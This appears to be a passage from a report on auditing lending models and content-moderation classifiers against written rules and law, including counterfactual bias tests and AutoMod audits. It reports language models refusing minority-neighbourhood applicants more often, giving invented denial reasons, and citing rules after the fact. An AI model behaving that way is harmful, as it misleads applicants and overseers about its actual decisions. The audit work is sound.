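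## Credit: checking lending models against underwriting rules and fair-lending law

A lending model has to satisfy two written policies: the lender's underwriting guideline, which sets out what a borrower must show to get a loan, and the law, which forbids some grounds for refusal and requires the lender to give reasons. A model can follow one and break the other. For example, if a guideline demanded a larger deposit in certain neighbourhoods, a model that applied it perfectly might still break the law.

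### The lender's guideline

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes the guideline that Erste Bank, an Austrian bank, uses for loans to companies. The guideline has 90 numbered paragraphs and seven annexes, and refers to 38 other documents. Some limits, such as the permitted probability of default, depend on the country and the type of customer. One annex lists 16 "policy exceptions", which are departures from the rules that the bank may permit if the application documents them. A reference policy for this guideline therefore has to allow approval of an application that breaks a requirement only if the application documents an exception.

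Voboril had a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each paragraph of the guideline and write a rule if the paragraph required something of the application. Five runs produced 34 to 36 rules each. Of the 37 different rules, 33 appeared in every run, including all 16 that an expert had marked as critical. The model therefore reads the guideline consistently, but it could have made the same mistake in all five runs. More than half the paragraphs produced no rule, because they govern matters such as approval procedures and monitoring, which an application doesn't record.

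The model then checked 11 real applications against 36 of the rules:

| Verdict | Checks |
|---|---|
| Compliant, or rule not applicable | 290 |
| Policy exception | 41 |
| Not compliant | 38 |
| Missing information | 25 |
| Needs manual review | 2 |

The bank knew of 13 policy exceptions in these applications, and the model flagged 11 of them. With so few exceptions, the true detection rate could be from about 55% to 98%. In one of the two misses, the model identified the exception but marked the application as compliant with the rule because the application already mentioned the exception. In the other, it failed to determine whether the conditions listed at the end of the document belonged to the new loan or an earlier one.

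The study gives no false-alarm rate, because Voboril and an expert reviewed only selected findings. Some were real problems that the bank's staff had overlooked, such as missing collateral. Others were wrong, and Voboril reports that the model tends to flag too much. Several rules can flag the same exception, so the 41 exception verdicts do not imply 30 false alarms. All 11 applications had known exceptions, so the test can't show how often the model would flag an application that has none.

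Voboril tested paperwork that people had prepared, not a lending model's decisions. But a lender could apply the same rules to applications that its model approved, to look for approvals with an undocumented exception. The lender would first need to measure how often the rules raise false alarms on applications that experts have reviewed in full.

### Forbidden grounds in US law

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance or exercise their consumer credit rights (LexBlog, 2026). Lawyers distinguish between disparate treatment, where a lender treats someone differently for one of these reasons, and disparate impact, where a neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others without a sufficient business justification.

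Whether the Act covers disparate impact is now in dispute. Regulation B, which implements the Act, had recognised disparate impact since 1977 under the name "effects test", according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026). In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test and stated in *12 CFR Part 1002* that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The change took effect on 21 July. Fair-housing groups and others have sued to overturn it but did not ask the court to suspend it during the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Two more organisations filed a second lawsuit on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

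Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that this law allows disparate-impact claims (NCSHA, *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*). The housing department, HUD, has proposed to remove its own disparate-impact regulations and leave the question to the courts. In August it was still taking comments on an expanded version of the proposal (HUD, 2026). Removing the regulations would not overturn the Supreme Court's decision.

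States can set their own disparate-impact rules. New Jersey's took effect in late 2025, and a mortgage lenders' association sued to stop them in September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*).

A checker has to record the type of loan, the state and the date in the reference policy. A gap in approval rates that comes from facts the lender may use could be unlawful for a mortgage but, under the current Regulation B, not for a car loan. Refusing someone because of race is forbidden for both. If the model's decision flips between a counterfactual pair of applications that differ only in race, that is evidence that the model uses race, but not that anyone at the lender intended it to. The distinction could matter to the CFPB, which now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to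 Regulation B* (2026).

### Reasons for refusal

US lenders must still explain why they refuse credit. According to *Hidden in the Reasons*, Regulation B requires them to give the specific, principal reasons, and citing their internal standards is not enough. The CFPB's summary of its April changes does not mention this duty. In a separate rule in May, the CFPB dropped denial reasons from the data it will collect on small-business loans, so outsiders will have less to check in that market.

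The leading EU case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. The explanation has to be intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court has to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

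The words "actually applied" seem to require a lender to describe the rule its model follows in practice. If the model departs from the lender's written guideline, quoting the guideline would not describe that rule.

A checker can test the stated reasons for a refusal by fixing the problems they cite and running the application again. Suppose a lender refuses a mortgage, citing the applicant's debts and the size of the deposit. The checker reduces the debts and raises the deposit together, to levels the guideline clearly accepts. If the model still refuses, the two stated reasons do not fully account for its decision.

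### Comparing a credit score with real defaults

Outsiders often can't run a lender's model at all. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, developed a method that needs only records of past loans, with each borrower's details, the score the model gave, and whether the borrower defaulted. It has four steps:

1. Put the scores on the same scale as the probability of default.
2. Fit a readable model, the mimic, to the scores.
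3. Fit a second model of the same form, the outcome model, to the actual defaults.
4. Compare what each fact contributes in the two models.

Both models add up separate contributions:

prediction = *h*₀ + Σ *h*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *h*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

Here *h*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) is the contribution of one fact, such as income, and *h*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) is the extra contribution of two facts together. Subtracting the outcome model's contribution from the mimic's shows whether the score treats a fact as riskier than actual defaults justify. A confidence interval around each difference helps separate real differences from noise.

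Tan and colleagues first tested the method on two police scores whose inputs were known. One adds 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point each for two others, and the mimic recovered those weights exactly. The Chicago police say the other score uses 8 of the 16 variables in the data, and the mimic assigned importance only to those 8.

They then applied the method to loans made from 2007 to 2011 by Lending Club, an online lender. Borrowers with a home mortgage were more likely to default on loans from 2007 and 2008, around the start of the housing crisis, than on later loans. This effect was clear in the outcome model but much weaker in the mimic. Tan and colleagues suggest that Lending Club was slow to update its scoring model as conditions changed.

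Hindsight is another possible explanation. The outcome model learned from defaults that happened after Lending Club had scored the loans, and a score from 2007 could not have used them. Also, neither model fit closely. The mimic's typical error was about 2.5 points on a scale from 2 to 36. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the outcome model ranked the defaulter as riskier only 69% of the time. A separate test checked whether the two models tended to make their largest errors on the same borrowers, as they would if both lacked the same useful information. It found little sign that the data lacked an important fact used by the score.

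The data covered only loans that Lending Club had financed, so they could not reveal a rule that kept people from getting loans. A score that treats mortgage holders more leniently than real defaults justify may be following the lender's written guideline exactly. A compliance check would therefore compare the mimic with the guideline rather than with defaults.

Tan and colleagues include race in the mimic even when the score does not use it. A score can still be biased through proxies, and they argue that leaving race out of the mimic makes such bias harder to find because the bias is spread across many permitted inputs.

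### The same application in two neighbourhoods

Neighbourhood is a well-known proxy for race in mortgage lending. *Hidden in the Reasons*, published in November 2026, tested whether neighbourhood affects language models' decisions. The researchers started with real 2023 mortgage applications from California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. Lenders had refused every application, and each came from a census tract (a small area used for statistics) with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents.

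For each application, the researchers made a second version set in a mostly White tract with a similar average income in the same metropolitan area. They kept the applicant's income, loan amount, debts and loan-to-value ratio the same and changed only two lines of the prompt, which gave the tract's income relative to the area and its percentage of minority residents. This produced 8,373 pairs.

Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters decided both versions under four prompts, making 267,936 decisions in total. The baseline prompt gave no advice about fairness. A "soft" prompt told the model to be unbiased and comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. An "explicit" prompt told it to ignore the neighbourhood, and a "role" prompt gave it the role of a fair-lending examiner. The table shows how much more often each model refused the minority-tract version, in percentage points, averaged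 over 15 combinations of state and group.

| Prompt | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.6 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 12.0 |
| Soft | 0.7 | 6.8 | 9.2 | 10.3 |
| Explicit | 0.1 | 4.6 | 8.2 | 5.6 |
| Role | 1.8 | 3.8 | 9.7 | 14.1 |

The largest gap was for Hispanic tracts in New York, where Llama-3.1 refused 54.7% of the minority-tract versions and 34.0% of the White-tract versions, a difference of 20.6 points when calculated from unrounded rates. By McNemar's test, the baseline gap was significant in all 15 combinations for Llama-3.1 but only two for Mistral. The averages give a group of 44 pairs the same weight as one of 1,690. Weighting by the number of pairs lowers Llama-3.1's average baseline gap from 12.0 to about 10.4 points.

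The explicit prompt can serve as a written policy, since it says that the minority percentage and other tract characteristics "must not influence your decision or reason codes." Under this policy, both versions of an application should get the same decision, so every flip violates it. The researchers had turned off random sampling, so noise between runs probably did not cause the flips. Llama-3.1's remaining gap of 5.6 points means that at least 5.6% of its decisions flipped, on average across the 15 combinations. The true share could be higher because opposite flips cancel out. For the same reason, Mistral's gap of 0.1 points does not prove that it followed the instruction.

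Under the baseline prompt, a small difference in tract income could explain some flips, and the prompt did not forbid the models from using it. The explicit prompt rules out tract income as well, so a flip caused by either line violates the policy.

The instruction more than halved Llama-3.1's gap but had little effect on Llama-Open-Finance or Qwen. Leaving the minority percentage out of the prompt is a simpler remedy, but the lender would then have to test whether the model infers the same information from an address or postcode.

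### Unequal reasons behind equal decisions

Each model also had to choose reasons for a refusal from the nine standard codes that US mortgage lenders report. The researchers compared these only for pairs in which the model refused both versions, so that differences in who was refused could not affect the result. Three of the four models gave more reasons for the minority-tract version in most combinations, and Qwen did so in at least half. The table shows some of the larger differences under the baseline prompt.

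| Model | Reason | Tracts | Minority-tract version | White-tract version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Other | Hispanic, New York | 51.3% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Collateral | Hispanic, New York | 39.7% | 25.4% |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Insufficient cash | Hispanic, New York | 35.3% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Incomplete application | Black, Illinois | 78.1% | 66.7% |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Credit history | Hispanic, Illinois | 57.9% | 49.6% |

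Mistral is the clearest example of why a checker should look at reasons. In the New York comparison for Hispanic tracts, it refused each version 20.9% of the time, so its decisions looked equal. But it gave "Other" as a reason far more often for the minority-tract version, and "Other" doesn't tell an applicant what to correct or dispute. Mistral refused only about 78 of these pairs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the same pattern appeared in 11 of the 15 combinations.

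The last row of the table shows a separate problem. Llama-Open-Finance gave credit history as a reason in about half of its refusals even for White tracts, although the prompt contained no information about it. A lender that passed this reason on would be giving applicants an invented explanation, whatever their neighbourhood.

The models' reasons also matched the original lenders' reasons poorly. The researchers measured overlap as the number of reasons both gave, divided by the number of different reasons either gave. If a lender cites debts and credit history, and a model cites debts, collateral and "Other", the overlap is 1/4. The average overlap ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. However, lenders' reasons are an imperfect standard. The researchers cite an analysis of mortgage data from 2018 to 2021 in which lenders also gave "Other" more often to applicants of colour than to comparable White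 applicants. Those lenders cited collateral less often for applicants of colour, whereas the models cited it more often for minority tracts.

Fairness instructions had mixed effects on the reasons given. At baseline, "Other" was significantly more common for the minority-tract version in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group. The soft prompt raised this to 35 and the role prompt to 29, but the explicit prompt lowered it to 15. The explicit prompt also reduced the number of combinations in which the minority-tract version received more reasons, from 47 to 23. A precise instruction therefore worked better here than a general appeal to fairness. But it also led Llama-3.1 to cite credit history more often for minority tracts in 10 of the 15 combinations, a difference that was absent at baseline.

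### Why names and neighbourhoods gave different results

Tripathy and Buckmann, by contrast, found almost equal mortgage approval rates when only the applicant's name differed. The choice of models cannot fully explain the difference between the two studies, because both included Llama 3.1 8B. It approved applicants from the two name groups equally often, but its refusal rate differed by 12.0 points between neighbourhoods.

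The difference in cues may explain much of the contrast. A name only hints at race, whereas the neighbourhood prompt stated the minority percentage as a number, in a list of facts that the model was supposed to weigh. Its presence on that list could easily lead a model to treat it as relevant. Because many fairness tests use names associated with race, developers may also have trained models to ignore such names, but not to ignore neighbourhood statistics.

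The rest of the prompt differed too. The prompts in the name study included a credit score for every applicant, but those in the neighbourhood study did not, because the public data do not include credit scores. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood because they lacked better information. They also put every prompt in the same chat format, which was not the one the models were trained on. This could have weakened the fairness instructions in particular, because they were in the part of the prompt that sets the model's general behaviour.

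One experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. A checker would run the same applications through the same model, in its own chat format, and vary the cue (a name, a minority percentage or only an address), with and without a credit score. If the neighbourhood gap disappeared when a credit score was included, missing information would be the likely cause. If the gap remained with the percentage but not with the address, the explicit number would be the more likely cause. A lender can check its own model without waiting for that result, but it should test every cue in its real applications, because a model that treats names equally can still treat neighbourhoods unequally.

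## Moderation: checking classifiers against platform rules

Online platforms use classifiers to screen posts and comments for breaches of their rules. These rules are harder to check than those for a benefit or a loan, because the deciding facts are seldom recorded in separate fields. Twitch, a live video platform with text chat, bans comments that spread negative stereotypes about a protected group, with or without a slur. It also bans hateful slurs, but allows some otherwise forbidden words as terms of endearment or in an empowering way if the intent is clear. A classifier therefore has to infer from one line of chat whom the writer is referring to and with what intent.

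Many of the terms in platform rules are open to interpretation, so a reference policy often has to allow more than one verdict. Platforms also revise their rules, but a classifier trained on past decisions keeps applying the old ones until someone retrains it.

### Keyword reliance in Twitch's AutoMod

Twitch offers streamers AutoMod, a classifier that holds suspect chat messages until the streamer or a moderator approves or rejects them. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited it in December 2024 and January 2025 for *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*. They opened channels that only they could see, used programs to post more than 107,000 messages from four research datasets, and recorded which ones reached the chat. They set every discrimination filter to its strictest level.

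| Source of the messages | Hateful messages blocked | Other messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| Messages that people wrote to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| Statements about minority groups, written by a language model | 7% | 2% |
| Twitter posts | 6% | 3% |
| All | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod let through 78% of the hateful messages overall. It missed nearly all the hate in the third and fourth collections, which is mostly implicit, relying on stereotypes or insinuation instead of slurs. Among the messages written to fool classifiers, it blocked hateful and harmless ones at the same rate.

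These figures do not directly measure compliance with Twitch's policy, because the labels follow each collection's own definition of hate or offence. Two further tests come closer to measuring it. In the first, the researchers took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had missed, confirmed by hand that none contained a slur, and replaced the name of the group in each with a slur for that group. Twitch blocked all 110 edited versions. Its rules forbid demeaning stereotypes in either wording, so both versions of each message should have received the same verdict.

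AutoMod may not have blocked all of these itself, because Shukla and colleagues suspect that Twitch runs an earlier filter that stops some slurs before they reach AutoMod. People in the chat would see the same result either way, but an engineer has to know which filter to repair.

The second test covered permitted uses of 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs. The researchers had GPT-4o write sentences that used the phrases in educational, empowering or neutral ways. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of them at its middle setting and 98.5% at its strictest. The rate for ordinary chat would be much lower, since 84% of the harmless messages in the main test passed. Some of the generated sentences may also not show their intent clearly enough to qualify for Twitch's exception, but one of the examples says that all LGBTQ people should live freely, which needs no exception.

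Together, the tests suggest that AutoMod's effective rule is to block a message if it contains certain words or phrases, regardless of its meaning. Other results fit this rule. About 90% of the hateful messages that AutoMod missed contained no swear words, while about 73% of the harmless messages it blocked in the collection designed to fool classifiers contained them. Many sensitive words also got through with minor spelling changes. The rest of the conversation doesn't seem to affect AutoMod's decisions either, because it blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether or not the researchers mixed in 100 harmless ones.

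AutoMod reports the fragment that triggered each block. To test the description further, a checker could compile these fragments into a word list and measure how often the list matches AutoMod's decisions on new messages, including those where AutoMod departs from the policy.

### Whether a cited rule is the rule applied

A language model with the policy in its prompt can quote the rule behind its verdict, but AutoMod cannot. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) examined such quotations for the social network Bluesky. They divided its policy into 177 rules: 11 definitions of labels such as "threat" and "rude", 88 rules from the community guidelines, and 78 detailed rules about what each label covers. Bluesky does not publish its moderators' instructions, so the researchers reconstructed the detailed rules, largely from the documentation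 of the company that supplies Bluesky's image classifier.

Researchers had Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 label 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated. After each decision, they asked the model to quote the passages from the rules that supported it. Gemma never cited 50.3% of the rules, Qwen never cited 47.5%, and neither model cited 40.1%.

A rule may go uncited because none of the posts involved it, even if the model would apply it. The posts came from nine categories of harm, such as nudity and threats, while the guidelines also cover piracy, scams and users who return after a ban. Finding out whether a model ignores a rule requires a test set designed for that purpose.

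The two models' disagreements often followed one of two patterns. Qwen tended to label adult content "porn" where Gemma chose a milder sexual label. Gemma labelled some posts "rude" that Qwen classified as acceptable. For those posts, Gemma more often cited the definition of "rude", and Qwen more often cited the exception for harsh criticism and for crude language that does not attack anyone.

Each model chose its quotations after it had decided, and a model asked to defend "acceptable" will naturally cite an exception. The quotations therefore don't show that Gemma overlooked the exception and Qwen applied it. The citations were more alike when the models agreed (a rank correlation of 0.82) than when they disagreed (0.58), but this would happen even if the quotations had no connection with how the models decided, because different labels call for different passages.

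The checker can test whether Qwen relies on the exception it cites by deleting that exception from the prompt. If Qwen does rely on it, some "acceptable" verdicts should change to "rude". The checker can also compare verdicts on the same crude phrase aimed at a delayed train and at a named person, which should differ. If neither change affects the verdicts, the citation is probably an after-the-fact justification.

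Even then, it may be unclear which model was right. Two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement, and could choose both or neither. Their agreement was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When one model chose "rude" and the other "acceptable", the researchers gave the same answer in 40% of cases. Gemma labelled a post with a crude joke about Christ "intolerance", and Qwen labelled it "rude". One researcher accepted both labels, and the other preferred Gemma's.

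### When disagreement with moderators is defensible

Platforms usually judge a classifier by how often it agrees with their moderators. Agreement is a poor measure of compliance if the rules permit two decisions, or if moderators enforce unwritten norms. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) proposed checking instead whether the rules could justify each decision. Both work for Reddit, where each community adds its own rules to the platform's. They tested the idea on more than 193,000 decisions that a model made about Reddit content, none of which affected live posts.

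A second language model, the auditor, receives the post, the rules, past cases and the proposed decision. It cites a rule and states whether the opposite decision would also be justified. It then rates the decision as robustly defensible, plausibly defensible or indefensible.

In a sample of 19,899 decisions that overrepresented contested posts, the model and the moderators disagreed 6,760 times. The auditor rated 5,449 of these decisions (80.6%) defensible and the other 1,311 indefensible. The measure can also count against a model, since the auditor rated about 6% of decisions indefensible even though they matched the moderators'.

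O'Herlihy and Català emphasise a 33-point gap in this sample between the share of defensible decisions (87.3%) and the *F*₁ score for agreement with moderators (54.3%). That comparison exaggerates the difference, because *F*₁ ignores posts that both the model and the moderators left up, while the share of defensible decisions includes them. The model agreed with the moderators in 66% of cases, so the like-for-like gap is about 21 points.

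How much the rules appear to permit also depends on how much of their text the auditor sees. The researchers audited 37,286 decisions from the community r/AskReddit three times, with increasingly detailed versions of the same rules:

| Rules shown to the auditor | Opposite decision also justified | Decision defensible |
|---|---|---|
| Headings only | 18.2% | 97.4% |
| Headings and short descriptions | 8.8% | 98.0% |
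| Full text with examples and exceptions | 7.4% | 98.1% |

More than half of the apparent ambiguity arose because the auditor saw only the rules' headings. A checker should therefore give the auditor the full rules before concluding that a case allows either verdict.

### Whether the measure excuses real errors

The measure is lenient towards mistaken approvals. To justify a removal, the auditor has to find a rule that the post breaks, but to justify an approval, it only has to find no violation. If the classifier and the auditor both miss implicit hate, the mistaken approval counts as defensible.

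An auditor biased towards the model seems more likely to rate many of its decisions defensible than few, which would produce the high rate O'Herlihy and Català found. They argue the opposite, that such an auditor would have rated few defensible. The risk of bias is greater if the same model makes the decisions and audits them, as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did in a calibration test on the contested sample.

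Their attempts to mislead the auditor give mixed evidence. When they reversed the decision in 123 cases, the auditor and a simple check on its citations caught 115. They also tried 77 cases in which the justification for the decision was unsound. The paper's text reports that the two checks caught 54 of these, but its detailed breakdown lists 38 caught and 39 missed. All 39 missed cases were approvals of posts that should have been removed.

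A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the auditor catches a share *c* of real errors and never condemns a defensible decision. Since it rated 19.4% of the disagreements indefensible, the true share of errors is

19.4% / *c*.

The true share is about 28% if *c* is 70%, as in the text, and about 39% if *c* is 49%, as in the breakdown. These figures are only illustrations, because the deliberately misleading cases were probably harder than ordinary ones. But even at 39%, most disagreements would be defensible, which supports the paper's main point, though not its exact percentage.

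The auditor's ratings of single posts are less dependable. The researchers had it rate 100 contested cases 1,000 times each, with little randomness allowed in its answers. In 44 of the cases, it called the decision indefensible in between 10% and 90% of runs. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with those of 121 people, but that comparison covered only 30 cases.

A checker who uses this measure should give a random sample of the excused disagreements, especially approvals, to people who know the rules but have not seen the auditor's reasoning. Running the auditor on an imaginary classifier that approves everything would also help. If that classifier scored nearly as well as the real one, a high score would be weak evidence of compliance.

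### How much the verdict depends on the written rules

A model can be given the rules and still decide mainly by something else. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, measured this for Laya, one of the fast decision models that Delaunay tested, and a similar model called Jev. The models had to name the rule a message broke or answer that it broke none. One test used Reddit comments and each community's own rules, and another used 3,302 sentences and Facebook's 41 hate speech rules.

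The researchers varied whether the model saw the written rules, five similar past cases with their outcomes, or both. They also varied whether it chose from a long list of every rule or a short list of only those broken in the five past cases. Both lists included "no rule broken". The table gives the share of exactly correct answers.

| Model and test | Long list: rules only | Long list: rules and past cases | Short list: past cases only | Short list: rules and past cases |
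|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 72.5% | 71.1% |
| Jev, all Reddit communities | 48.4% | 53.6% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Jev, Facebook | 29.4% | 51.6% | 50.9% | 50.8% |
| Laya, six large Reddit communities | 38.1% | 36.7% | 46.9% | 48.9% |
| Laya, all Reddit communities | 35.8% | 37.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% |
| Laya, Facebook | 6.2% | 15.5% | 22.6% | 22.6% |

Adding past cases to the rules improved Jev's accuracy by 5 to 22 points, but adding the rules to past cases hardly changed it. Even the rules' names were unnecessary. When the researchers replaced them with arbitrary codes in the Facebook test, Jev scored 52.5% from past cases alone. Since it had only codes to choose from, it could hardly have been applying Facebook's policy and must have been matching each sentence to similar past cases.

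The written rules changed the verdicts even where accuracy stayed stable. In the large Reddit communities, adding the rules made Laya much more lenient. It recognised 87.6% of harmless comments, up from 65.2%, but named the right rule for only 10.2% of violations, down from 28.6%. The requests in the table were shortened to fit Laya's limits. With full-length requests, adding Facebook's rules to the past cases made Jev stricter but no better at choosing the right rule. The share of violations it flagged rose from 88.8% to 94.8%, while its accuracy fell from 51.6% to 45.9%.

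Past cases may help partly because they reveal moderators' unwritten norms. A model that learned those norms would become more accurate without following the written policy any more closely. It could also copy old mistakes, as DeepSeek did in Yao and colleagues' experiments.

The policy text can matter more for other models. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models no past cases, adding the detailed rules to Bluesky's label definitions roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and brought their decisions closer to those of human annotators. For the best model, examples of moderated posts worked about as well as the full policy, with *F*₁ scores of 0.59 and 0.60 on 1,000 randomly chosen posts. Fewer than 30 of those posts broke the rules, so small differences between scores mean little.

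The most direct test is to keep the post fixed and change the policy, which also shows whether a classifier can adapt when a platform revises its rules. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 265 images. A model scores on a pair of policies, one that permits an image and one that forbids it, only if it gets both verdicts right. Random guessing would score about 25 out of 100. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier trained on a fixed list of harms, scored 1.6, so it almost never changed its verdict correctly when the policy changed. The best general-purpose model scored 50.6, and a model the researchers trained on such pairs scored 72.1.

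The study did not cover text posts, but a checker can easily adapt the method. If a platform has just decided to allow a reclaimed slur, the checker would run the classifier on the same messages under the old and new rules and count how many verdicts change as they should.

### Divergences that tests can and cannot settle

Relying on keywords and ignoring exceptions are the easiest divergences from policy to demonstrate, because a checker can write messages that the policy clearly forbids or allows. For each sensitive word, the checker needs an attack that uses it, an equally clear attack that avoids it, and a permitted use. A classifier that blocks both messages containing the word but passes the attack without it is reacting to the word. The checker can choose words from rules like those J-Miner extracted for toxicity and base the permitted uses on the policy's exceptions.

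Such tests cannot show whether a joke breaks the rules when competent readers disagree about it, though a counterfactual pair can still show that a model removes the joke about one religion and allows it about another. Tests also cannot show whether a community's unwritten norm should count as policy. The platform or the community has to decide that, preferably in writing, before a checker can call the model's decision a divergence.
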